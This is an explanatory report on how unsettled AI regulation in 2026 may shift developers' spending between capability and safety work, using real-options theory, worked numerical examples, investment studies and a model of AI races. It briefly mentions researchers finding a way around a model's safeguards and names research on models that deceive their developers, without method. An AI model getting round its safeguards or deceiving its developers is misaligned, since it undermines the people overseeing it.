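# How uncertainty about AI rules affects investment in AI capabilities and AI safety

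## Two kinds of AI investment and the unsettled rules they face

Regulatory uncertainty means that a company does not know which rules will apply to it, when they will take effect, how strictly officials will enforce them, or whether they will last. Economists have long studied how it affects investment in industries such as electricity and medicine. Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) spend money both on making their systems more capable and on making them safer, and unsettled rules may affect the two kinds of spending differently. The uncertainty might delay both, only the safety work, or neither, or it might even lead companies to do the safety work sooner.

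A developer settling its budget in December 2026 might have $500 million left to assign. It could buy more training compute, the chip time used to build a model, and expect to sell a stronger product next year. Or it could fund a safety programme, which would cover outside testers, tighter security, staff who watch for misuse, and the records and audits a regulator may ask for. The company can estimate what a stronger model would earn. The safety programme lowers the chance of a disaster and may also help the company comply with the law, but its legal value depends on rules that legislators have not finished writing and on a federal framework that the US government has not published.

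Three terms from finance help describe this choice. The present value of a future sum is what that sum is worth today. If a company can earn 10% a year elsewhere, $110 million arriving in a year is worth $100 million to it now. A sunk cost is money that the company cannot get back. The cost of chips is only partly sunk, because the developer can resell them or rent them out, but money spent on an auditor's fee, or on electricity and staff time for a finished training run, is entirely sunk. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make a real-world investment now or later. A developer that has not yet built a reporting system for a law still under debate holds such an option, and gives it up when it spends the money. The option is valuable because the developer may learn more about the law before deciding.

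### Spending on capability and spending on safety

Capability investment pays for things that make AI systems able to do more, such as chips, training runs and research on stronger models. Safety investment pays for work that lowers the chance or size of harm from AI systems, including alignment research (work on getting a system to do what its developers intend), testing, security and monitoring.

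General safety investment is useful under almost any rule, or under none. One example is guarding a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Whoever steals the weights has the model, so a developer would want to guard them whatever the law required. Another example is research on whether a model deceives its developers.

Rule-specific safety investment pays off mainly if legislators adopt one particular rule. Illinois's July 2026 law on "frontier" models (the most advanced general-purpose systems) provides examples. An engrossed, not yet final, text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format and to hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. It also specifies what the audit report must contain, including a list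 of the people involved and the lead auditor's signature. Some of this work might reduce harm even if the act did not require it, but few developers would then pay for the exact format or for an audit of compliance with this particular act.

A lot of spending falls in between. The same Illinois text gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. To meet that deadline, a developer needs monitoring good enough to notice the incident, which is useful anywhere, and a procedure for filing with two Illinois offices, which is useful only for complying with Illinois's rules.

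Some work also counts as both safety and capability. Teaching a model to follow instructions faithfully makes it less likely to do damage and more useful to buyers. In June 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released two products built on one underlying model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 went to the general public with the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied, and in the month before launch Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them. One safeguard, a set of smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests, also blocked some harmless ones, so in a narrow sense it reduced the model's capability. But it also allowed Anthropic to sell the rest of the model's abilities widely. An accountant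 could justify recording those employees' salaries as either safety or capability spending, so any figure for a company's "safety spending" depends on how someone classified cases like this.

### What a developer may not know about a rule

A rule can be uncertain in its content, timing, jurisdiction, enforcement or durability. As of December 2026, American and European law includes examples of all five.

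The federal bills before Congress differ widely in what they would require. In June 2026, two House members, one from each party, released a draft that would make large developers address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that by September, Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI firms (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm) and a federal power to block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Disclosure takes staff time, but a blocked release could cost a developer most of the return on a training run. Congress has passed neither draft, and *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel,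 2026) described lawmakers as more willing to regulate than before but unlikely to do it quickly.

AI rules can remain unclear even after a law is enacted. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's frontier-model law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025 while complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed a rewritten version on March 27, 2026, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the state's financial regulator has broad authority to write further rules under it. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a similar problem in Europe, where a reporting duty is already enacted but what frontier-model developers must report to the authorities depends on one disputed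 definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software package service, and the institute thinks the duty's unclear scope may be part of the reason.

The US executive branch has gone further and kept the content of its framework secret. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It told agencies to design, within 60 days, a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to "covered frontier models" for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. The order states that it does not create mandatory licensing. Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined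 to publish it (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, 2026). The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed among the unknowns which models the framework covers and who has access to its text.

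The timing of rules can be uncertain even when their content is fairly clear. The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and most of its provisions were to apply from August 2, 2026, including duties for "high-risk" systems such as those used in hiring. The EU then postponed the high-risk duties in an amending regulation that came into force on July 27, six days before the old deadline, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until December 2, 2027, and systems that serve as safety components in regulated products have until August 2, 2028. Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* explains that the technical standards and support companies needed were not yet in place. Companies that had prepared on schedule spent money earlier than they had to, while those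 that had counted on a delay could not be sure of one until the final weeks. Labelling duties for AI-generated content were postponed only to December 2, 2026, and ComplexDiscovery (2026) pointed out that the EU's AI Office was still due to take up full enforcement on August 2.

Jurisdiction is the question of whose rules apply and to whom. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order against state AI laws. The order directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome", and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states that had them, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). The task force was formed on January 9, 2026. States continued to legislate. California had passed a frontier-model law in 2025, New York finished its own in March 2026, and Illinois followed on July 6 with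 the first state requirement for independent audits. Most of the Illinois act applies from January 1, 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

How much this conflict matters to developers is debatable. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three state laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in those states anyway. Another firm's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) is more cautious, finding that New York's act is closer to California's than before but still differs markedly in places. The federal threat is also credible, since the Justice Department moved to join a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) considers this the first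 federal attempt since the December order to void a state AI law. The three frontier-model laws, however, address catastrophic risks rather than bias.

Uncertainty about enforcement means not knowing how officials will use their existing powers. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. On June 12 it received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. The concern turned out to involve a report by Amazon researchers on a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic, which is an interested party, says weaker models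 already on the market could find the same software flaws. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to general use on July 1.

Export controls already existed, but a developer could hardly have predicted that officials would apply them to a model already on public sale, ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing. Anthropic had tested its safeguards with the US government and others in the weeks before launch, but this did not prevent the directive. In late June, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, sees the whole sequence as licensing in practice. Axios' *AI+ Government* described the approach as case-by-case intervention without clear rules.

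Developers also cannot be sure how long a rule will last. Early in his second term, President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI and took a deregulatory line. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) treats the June 2026 order as a notable departure from that line, and recounts that on May 21 the White House withdrew an earlier draft, which would reportedly have asked for up to 90 days of access. The legal footing is also weak. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop any compulsory permit scheme that lacked a basis in statute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more oversight and a sharp rise in AI legislation. At the state level, a developer knows what the Illinois audit must contain and that it starts on January 1, 2028, but not whether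 Congress will have overridden the act by then. The engrossed Illinois text reduces this risk somewhat by letting developers comply through equivalent federal rules, if the state designates any.

### Expected strictness and the spread around it

Companies that complain of uncertainty about rules are sometimes objecting to their strictness. Suppose a developer is sure that a coming rule will cost it $50 million. If it instead sees an even chance of paying nothing or $100 million, the expected cost (the average of the possible costs, weighted by their probabilities) is still $50 million. The rule's expected strictness is the same, but the gap between the lowest and highest possible cost has grown from zero to $100 million. Economists call this change a mean-preserving spread. A developer that is certain of a $100 million bill faces a rule twice as strict, with no uncertainty.

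The distinction between strictness and uncertainty matters more for AI than for most industries, because expected strictness tends to push the two kinds of investment in opposite directions. A stricter rule makes a finished model slower or costlier to sell, which lowers the return on capability investment. It raises the return on rule-specific safety investment, which is worth little unless the rule is adopted. Anyone who mistakes a rise in expected strictness for a rise in uncertainty could therefore wrongly conclude that uncertainty had shifted money from capability to safety.

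Real events usually change both the expected cost of regulation and the uncertainty about it. The June 12 directive raised the average cost that a developer should expect from federal intervention and widened the range of actions officials might take. The European postponement made the AI Act more lenient even for a company whose duties stayed the same, because at a 10% rate of return, moving a €10 million compliance bill from August 2026 to December 2027 reduces its present value to about €8.8 million. It also added uncertainty, because companies learned that a date in the Act can change days before it falls due.

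The secrecy of the federal framework comes closer to a pure case of spread. If officials published the August text, its requirements would not change, but developers who have not seen it could stop guessing. Expected strictness might still shift a little, since their average guess may have been too high or too low.

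## The case that uncertain rules delay both kinds of investment

A company that expects to learn soon which rule it will face may do better to wait before investing, even when a project looks profitable today. This applies to a safety programme as much as to a stronger model, because either could turn out to be a mistake under one of the possible rules.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer can invest today or wait until next year, when legislators will have chosen either a strict rule or a lenient one, each equally likely. Assume for simplicity that money next year is worth as much as money today and that waiting costs nothing. A safety project and a capability project each cost $100 million. The safety project is worth $220 million under the strict rule, which requires the work, but only $20 million under the lenient one. The capability project is worth $90 million under the strict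 rule and $180 million under the lenient one.

If the developer invests in safety today, the project is worth $120 million on average, so the average profit is $20 million. If it waits, it will invest only under the strict rule, making $120 million half of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $60 million. The capability project yields an average of $35 million if the developer invests today and $40 million if it waits, because it will then invest only under the lenient rule. Since waiting has the higher average for both projects, the developer delays both investments.

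| $ million | Safety project | Capability project |
|---|---|---|
| Value under the strict rule | 220 | 90 |
| Value under the lenient rule | 20 | 180 |
| Average value | 120 | 135 |
| Average profit from investing now | 20 | 35 |
| Average profit from waiting | 60 | 40 |
| Gain from waiting | 40 | 5 |

Now suppose the developer knew for certain that the safety project was worth $120 million and the capability project $135 million. Investing today would still yield $20 million and $35 million, but waiting could not improve those returns because there would be nothing to learn. Any cost of delay, even a week of lost sales, would make the developer go ahead with both. Since the average values are the same as before, the earlier delay was caused only by the spread of possible values.

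Waiting has value only if at least one possible rule would make the project worth less than it costs. If the safety project were worth either $110 million or $130 million, the developer would want it under both rules, so knowing the rule would not change its decision. The example also gives the developer a much stronger reason to delay the safety project than the capability project. If waiting cost more than $5 million, perhaps because of competition, the developer would start the capability project now.

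Delaying an investment can be more profitable even when the delay means losing revenue. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move permanently to $150 or $50, with even odds, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now yields an average profit of $300 in today's money. Waiting a year raises this to $386, even though the company gives up the first $100 of revenue, because it can choose not to build if the price falls.

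The company in this example would build now only if the factory cost less than $642. To get it built now, a government would have to offer a subsidy of about $158, a fifth of the cost. If the government could instead guarantee that the price stayed at $100, the company would build at once without a subsidy. Pindyck notes that unpredictable government policy can have the same effect as an unpredictable price, and concludes that stability and credibility may do more for investment than tax incentives or interest rates.

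### How much a project must be worth

The value of a real project may change many times, and the company can keep putting off its decision. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a company should invest if the project's value follows a random path and the opportunity never expires. Their answer is a trigger ratio, which is how many times its cost a project must be worth before investing now beats waiting:

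trigger ratio = b / (b − 1)

b = 1/2 − (r − d)/s² + √( ((r − d)/s² − 1/2)² + 2r/s² )

Here r is the yearly interest rate on a safe asset, and d is the share of the project's value that the company loses each year by waiting, for example in forgone profits. Volatility, s, is the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in the project's value. The number b is an intermediate step in the calculation. As volatility rises, b falls towards 1 and the trigger ratio grows.

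If r and d are both 0.04 and s is 0.2, the terms in r − d drop out, leaving b = 1/2 + √(1/4 + 2) = 2. The trigger ratio is 2, so a $100 million project must be worth $200 million before the company should start. If s doubles to 0.4, b falls to about 1.37 and the ratio rises to about 3.7. The table shows the ratio for other values, with the interest rate at 4%.

| Volatility (s) | Waiting costs 4% a year (d = 0.04) | Waiting costs 8% a year (d = 0.08) |
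|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |

Pindyck considers volatilities of 0.2 and 0.3 conservative for many projects. He also shows that the result does not depend on managers disliking risk, since a company that cares only about average profit would still wait.

Greater uncertainty can make a company more valuable while it builds less, because its options to invest are worth more. Pindyck's example is the oil industry in the mid-1980s, when oil prices fell and became harder to predict. Oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. An AI developer's valuation could therefore rise even while unsettled rules were delaying its investment.

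The direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact ratios. The formula assumes that a project's value drifts gradually, but a new law can change it in a day. Developers also have little history to help them estimate how much AI rules change a project's value.

### The bad news principle

If the safety project in the worked example were worth $1 billion under the strict rule instead of $220 million, investing now would yield $410 million on average and waiting would yield $450 million, so the gain from waiting would still be $40 million. If instead the project's value under the lenient rule fell from $20 million to zero, the gain from waiting would rise to $50 million. The gain depends only on the bad outcome, here the lenient rule, because the developer would invest under the strict rule anyway.

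Maoz, an economist at the University of Haifa, attributes this "bad news principle" to Ben Bernanke's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (1983). In the working-paper version, Bernanke (1980) says a company should invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance that new information will reveal a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake. For the safety project, the cost of delay would have to exceed half of $80 million, or $40 million. The principle holds exactly only when the cost of delay does not depend on the size of the gain in the good outcome. If waiting meant losing a tenth of the eventual profit, a larger profit would make waiting more expensive.

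For AI developers, strict rules are bad news for capability investment, while lax rules are bad news for safety investment. The Senate negotiators' proposed power to block unsafe models gives a developer more reason to delay a training run. The chance that Congress will override state laws gives it more reason to put off preparing for Illinois's audits. Both proposals also change how strict a developer expects the rules to be, so it would not be responding to uncertainty alone.

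Bernanke's own example also involves two kinds of investment. Oil exporters have unexpectedly formed a cartel, and nobody knows whether it will last. Investors can build machines that use a lot of energy, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which are better if it survives. Both kinds earn something in every case and idle money earns nothing, yet investors may build neither for a time. If the cartel survives long enough to convince them that it is permanent, they put all their saved money into energy-saving machines at once. Higher potential profits may not prevent the pause. Bernanke shows that multiplying the best return by a thousand, the middle one by a hundred and the worst by ten could stop investment altogether, because the returns would be further apart and choosing wrongly would cost more.

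The theory holds only if a company can learn something by waiting. Bernanke points out that uncertainty does not affect the decision to invest if it is unlikely to shrink soon. A developer that expects Congress to argue about AI for another five years gains little by delaying a project this year.

### Investment before and after a decision

Stokey's *Wait-and-See* (2013) models companies that are waiting for a single government decision. A company receives a steady flow of projects, such as sites for new shops, and must choose once and for all how much to invest in each. It knows that the tax rate will change on a certain date, but not what the new rate will be. Stokey proves that the company always stops investing for some period just before that date. It lets projects pile up, then invests in a burst once it knows the rate. The burst is larger if the new rate is low.

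In her numerical example, the tax rate is 20% and the company learns six months ahead that it will rise to either 22% or 42%, with nearly even odds. The company stops investing for the whole six months, even though the gains from better information are small. If it knew the new rate from the start, it would begin adjusting immediately.

Two of Stokey's other results show that a pause in investment is easy to misread or miss. Companies can also delay projects when they are certain that a tax cut is coming, because they want to invest when taxes are lower, so the delay comes from the expected cut rather than from uncertainty. And when the date of the decision is random, companies may not pause at all if the decision is unlikely to come soon.

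Stokey wrote about taxes but suggests that the same reasoning applies to regulation. If it applied to AI, developers would postpone many rule-specific safety projects while a bill was close to a vote, then start them together once it passed. Capability projects would also cluster after the vote, and more of them would go ahead if the law was lenient. The pause depends on each project being largely reserved for one company, since rivals who could take the same project would race to start it.

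### Evidence from whole economies

To test these theories, researchers need a measure of policy uncertainty. Baker, Bloom and Davis built one from ten leading US newspapers in *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty* (2015; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2016). Each month they counted the articles that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "Congress", "regulation" or "White House", and divided by the total number of articles. As a check, trained students read 12,000 articles and judged whether they discussed policy uncertainty. An index based on the students' judgements closely followed the computer-generated one, with a correlation of 0.86 in quarterly data.

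The researchers then looked at 22,358 US companies between 1985 and 2012 and found that those in industries that sold more to the federal government cut investment more when the index rose. The index rose by 131% from 2005–06 to 2011–12. For a company that made a quarter of its sales to the government, the estimates imply that this rise cut quarterly investment by 0.67% of the value of its plant and equipment, about a tenth of the 6.6% that the average company invested. Financial companies also invested less when newspapers wrote more about uncertain financial regulation. Uncertainty about regulation is closer to the situation of AI developers than uncertainty about government purchasing is. In a separate model of the whole US economy, a similar rise in the index came before a fall of about 6% in investment.

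Gulen and Ion (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, used a version of the same index that also reflected expiring tax provisions and disagreement among forecasters. Their sample covered 10,278 US companies from 1987 to 2013. According to Szudejko (2016), in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment (Digest Summary)*, investment rates fell by about 8.7% on average when the index doubled, and the effect could last up to eight quarters. Gulen and Ion attribute roughly a third of the 32% fall in US corporate investment between 2007 and 2009 to policy uncertainty.

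Gulen and Ion found that uncertainty reduced investment more in companies whose investments were harder to reverse. This gives some support to the theory, which predicts this difference. *Does Policy Uncertainty Affect Mergers and Acquisitions?* (Bonaime, Gulen and Ion, 2016) reports the same pattern for takeovers, where uncertainty discouraged the less reversible deals most.

*The cost of not knowing* (Andersson, Bobasu and colleagues, 2026), a review by European Central Bank economists, reaches similar conclusions for the euro area. It estimates that a typical jump in policy uncertainty lowers business investment by 1.2%, with the strongest effect after about three quarters. A second method gives a fall of about 2%. With both methods, investment falls more than household spending.

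These effects are moderate. A cut of 8.7% to a $500 million budget would be about $44 million, so the average company trims its plans, whereas the simple models predict that it would stop investing altogether. The effects may be even smaller for some leading AI developers. *Economic Policy Uncertainty and Firm-Level Investment*, by Kang, Lee and Ratti, found that policy uncertainty did not seem to influence the largest 20% or so of listed companies. Several leading AI developers are that large or have backers that are.

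Most of these studies also measure spending on buildings and equipment, which includes data centres but leaves out most safety work, since that consists largely of salaries, software and research. Andersson and colleagues found that when uncertainty rose, European companies cut research and other intangible investment much less than machinery. They suggest that intangible investment often pays off in many possible futures, and that interrupting research destroys knowledge. Both reasons apply well to general safety investment and to much of capability research, but poorly to a reporting system built for one state's law.

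### Whether weak economies cause the uncertainty

Policy uncertainty and low investment might go together because a weak economy causes both. In a recession, companies invest less for ordinary reasons such as falling sales, while politicians propose more policies and journalists write more about them.

Akey, Julio and Liu (2023), in *Endogenous Policy Uncertainty*, tested this possibility on twelve text-based indices, including the one by Baker and colleagues. For most of them, earlier economic conditions such as employment, industrial production and consumer sentiment explained more than half of the variation over time. The researchers split each index into the part that these conditions explained and the part they did not. Only the explained part predicted lower investment. The remainder still rose around elections, the September 11 attacks and the dispute over the US debt ceiling, but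 it had no relationship with investment in most tests and a positive one in some.

This is a serious problem for the simplest studies, which compare years of high and low uncertainty. Akey and colleagues conclude that these indices mix policy uncertainty with the state of the economy so thoroughly that a correlation cannot isolate the effect of policy uncertainty. They do not conclude that policy uncertainty is harmless. Baker and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with their economy-wide results. When they added a survey of consumer confidence to their model, the estimated effect on industrial production shrank by a third to a half.

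One reply is to compare companies within the same period, as Baker and colleagues did with government suppliers. A recession that hits all companies equally cannot explain why the more exposed ones cut back further, but a recession that hits government suppliers harder for unrelated reasons could. Gulen and Ion instead controlled for many measures of general economic uncertainty. Karolyi, in *A New Look at the Financial Consequences of Economic Policy Uncertainty*, was struck by how well their result survived these controls.

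Elections provide a cleaner test because their dates don't depend on the state of the economy. Candace Jens studied 8,200 US companies between 1984 and 2008. They reduced capital spending by an average of 5% before elections for governor in their home states, and by as much as 15% if the race was close, according to her university's Freeman School of Business. The 5% figure is more reliable, because a weak economy might both make a race closer and reduce investment. Brandon Julio, one of the critics of the newspaper indices, also found in a 2012 study with Youngsuk Yook that companies in many countries invest less in election years, so his criticism of the indices doesn't apply to the evidence from elections.

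Andersson and colleagues tried to isolate jumps in uncertainty that the economy did not cause. Their main estimate uses ten episodes in which they judged that outside events had raised uncertainty, including the Brexit referendum and the 2025 American tariff announcements. Their second method uses increases in the price of gold around such events, since nervous investors buy gold. Both methods work only if the chosen events affected investment solely through uncertainty. That is doubtful for tariffs, which also make trade more expensive. The review itself warns that a popular index of trade uncertainty may partly reflect actual changes in policy.

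An experiment can separate the effect of uncertainty from that of a weak economy. In one by Dibiasi, Mikosch and Sarferaz (2025), an increase in uncertainty made Swiss managers expect to invest significantly less in the short and medium term. The managers might have acted differently with real budgets, though.

Evidence from the elections and the experiment together makes it likely that policy uncertainty delays some investment. The newspaper indices are a poor guide to the size of this effect, which is probably smaller than the correlations suggest.

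### The patchwork of state AI laws

The AI industry argues that a patchwork of state laws discourages development because it makes compliance expensive and leaves developers unsure what they may build and sell. It wants a single federal law that overrides state laws. Londono (2026) makes a similar case in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls a regulatory patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and says the United States has already learned this from other digital technologies.

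State regulation of AI is growing. On December 1, 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, published a review of the year's state activity on AI. The review found interest from both parties, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). In a debate that same week, a Utah lawmaker, an industry representative and a privacy advocate took competing positions on whether Congress should step in (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

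The industry's argument combines a complaint about cost with one about uncertainty. Suppose three states each require a report that costs $2 million to prepare. If those laws were certain to last, complying with the patchwork would cost a developer $6 million, but the developer would have no reason to wait. Now suppose there is an even chance that Congress will override all three laws before the reports are due. The expected cost falls to $3 million, but the developer has a reason to delay the work, because it may never need the reports.

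The three state laws on frontier models also overlap, since all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The greater uncertainty is whether the laws will survive, and the campaign for a federal override adds to it until Congress settles the matter. Congress could remove that uncertainty by overriding the laws or by credibly promising to leave them alone. Since either would work, the case for an override has to rest on the cost of complying with several laws, or on doubts about what other states will do next.

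## The case that uncertain rules delay safety but not capabilities

The worked example assumed that a developer loses nothing by waiting a year, which is unrealistic for a stronger model because rivals would use the year to win the developer's customers. The rivalry loss is the part of a project's value that a company loses to competitors by waiting. A compliance programme may have almost no rivalry loss, since a competitor that hires an auditor first takes nothing from anyone else. Competition could therefore remove the reason to delay capability investment but not the reason to delay safety investment.

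### Adding rivals to the worked example

Suppose a year's delay would reduce the capability project's value by 40%. Under the lenient rule, the project would be worth $108 million next year instead of $180 million, for a profit of $8 million. Under the strict rule, the developer would still not go ahead. Waiting would therefore yield $4 million on average, compared with $35 million for investing today, so the developer invests before knowing the rule.

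A much smaller rivalry loss, anything above about 6%, would also make the developer invest in the capabilities project now, because waiting was only $5 million better. The developer would start the safety project now only if a year's delay reduced that project's value by more than about 36%.

| Share of value lost by waiting | Capability project: average profit from waiting ($ million) | Safety project: average profit from waiting ($ million) |
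|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 60 |
| 10% | 31 | 49 |
| 20% | 22 | 38 |
| 40% | 4 | 16 |
| *Average profit from investing now* | *35* | *20* |

The trigger-ratio formula gives a similar result. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010), a survey of this research, explains that expecting rivals to enter a company's market works like a higher yearly cost of waiting, d. With an interest rate of 4% and a volatility of 0.2, raising d from 0.04 to 0.12 cuts the ratio from 2 to about 1.2. A $100 million capability project then needs to be worth only about $123 million before the developer should start, while a safety project with the same cost and no rivalry loss still needs to be worth $200 million. The survey warns that this shortcut takes the rivals' behaviour as given and does not explain why they enter when they do.

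### Why a second company can destroy the option to wait

Option games fill this gap by combining real options with game theory. Each company chooses when to invest, knowing that its rivals face the same choice. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) describes the simplest case, in which two identical companies can invest in the same opportunity and the first to invest gets all of it.

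Suppose the project costs $100 million and a company with no rivals would wait until it was worth $200 million. If one of two competing companies plans to invest when the project is worth $200 million, the other does better by investing at $199 million, which gives the first a reason to invest at $198 million. This continues until they would invest when the project is worth barely more than it costs. At that point the option to wait is worthless, and greater uncertainty no longer makes either company wait for a higher value.

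Few markets are this harsh. In an influential 2002 model by Grenadier, companies share a market and add capacity over time, yet competition still pushes them to invest close to the point where they break even. Novy-Marx (2009), in *Preempting Preemptive Investment*, criticizes that model because the companies commit to their whole investment plan at the start and cannot react to each other. When he let them react, the same pattern of investment was still possible, but the companies could also collude by holding back investment as a monopolist would. To do this, they must see each other's investments and respond immediately.

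More rivals do not always lead to earlier investment either. Chevalier-Roignant and colleagues describe a model with three companies in which the first company to invest does so later than it would with one rival, but earlier than it would with none. The second company hurries to enter before the third, which shortens the first company's time alone in the market.

Weeds found a more serious exception. In her main model, two companies compete for a patent, and research takes an unpredictable amount of time to succeed, so a company that starts second can still win. Over a range of patent values, each knows that if it starts, the other will follow at once. Because starting research would set off a race, both may wait longer than a company without rivals would.

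Greater uncertainty can make this shared restraint easier to achieve, so unsettled rules could in principle lead AI developers to hold back together. But the leading developers are already racing to train stronger models, and a company that paused first could not be sure that the others would follow.

### Evidence from a laboratory and a housing market

*Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) tested how rivals affected when 72 undergraduates chose to invest. Each student watched a project's value rise and fall and could press a key to invest, earning the value minus a private cost of between 50 and 80 points. The project could disappear at any moment. Students without rivals typically invested at a value of about 80 in one version and 87 in another, where waiting was more valuable. In groups of three, where only the first to invest earned anything, students typically invested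 at 66 or 67 in both versions.

Competition therefore made the students invest sooner and largely ignore a change that had mattered when they had no competitor. But the experiment did not directly test a change in volatility, because the two versions differed in how quickly the project's value tended to grow and how likely it was to disappear.

*Irreversible investment, real options, and competition* (Bulan, Mayer and Somerville, 2009) studied how price volatility affects construction, using 1,214 condominium projects built in Vancouver between 1979 and 1998. A typical increase in local price volatility unrelated to the broader market reduced the chance that a builder would start a project by 13%, about as much as a 9% fall in prices. But it had almost no effect on the 5% of projects with the most potential competitors nearby. This difference is hard to explain by dislike of risk alone, because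 cautious builders would hesitate in crowded neighbourhoods too.

Both studies support the claim that competition gives firms less reason to delay investing in capabilities. However, they concern uncertainty about the value of projects rather than about rules, and neither involves anything like safety work. Only the theory supports the claim that firms would still delay investing in safety.

### The rush before an exemption closes

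A developer may also hurry because a coming rule will exempt existing systems. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act exempted most high-risk systems already on the market before August 2, 2026, unless their designs later changed significantly.

Suppose the strict rule in the worked example exempted every model trained before it took effect. A capability project started today would then be worth $180 million under either rule, for a guaranteed profit of $80 million. Waiting would still yield $40 million on average, so the developer would have a reason to hurry even without rivals. If the strict rule had only a 50% chance of including the exemption, investing today would yield $57.5 million on average, which is still better than waiting.

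The expected strictness of the rule causes this rush, and uncertainty about whether the rule will pass weakens the rush. If the strict rule and its exemption were both certain, a developer that waited would earn nothing, and the advantage of training now would double from $40 million to $80 million. If the lenient rule were certain, training now would have no advantage.

An exemption would also reduce safety investment, because a developer could sell an exempt model without doing the work that the strict rule required, at least until its next model.

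### Models of AI races

Competition may also affect how much safety work a developer does. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its system works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

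A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, losing is as bad to the team as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. The cost is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The gain and the cost balance at:

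s = µ / (e × n), or 1 if the result is greater than 1

If µ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race ends in disaster half the time. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance of disaster to 80%. Teams take full precautions only if µ is at least e × n, where n is the number of teams. This can happen, for instance, if skill matters much more than cutting corners (a high µ) or if teams do not much mind losing (a low e).

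Knowing more about rivals can increase the danger. If the two teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because the stronger team cuts its precautions when the other is close behind.

The model contains no government, so the teams face no uncertainty about rules, yet they still neglect safety. So if safety spending is low while AI rules are unsettled, that is weak evidence that the uncertainty caused it.

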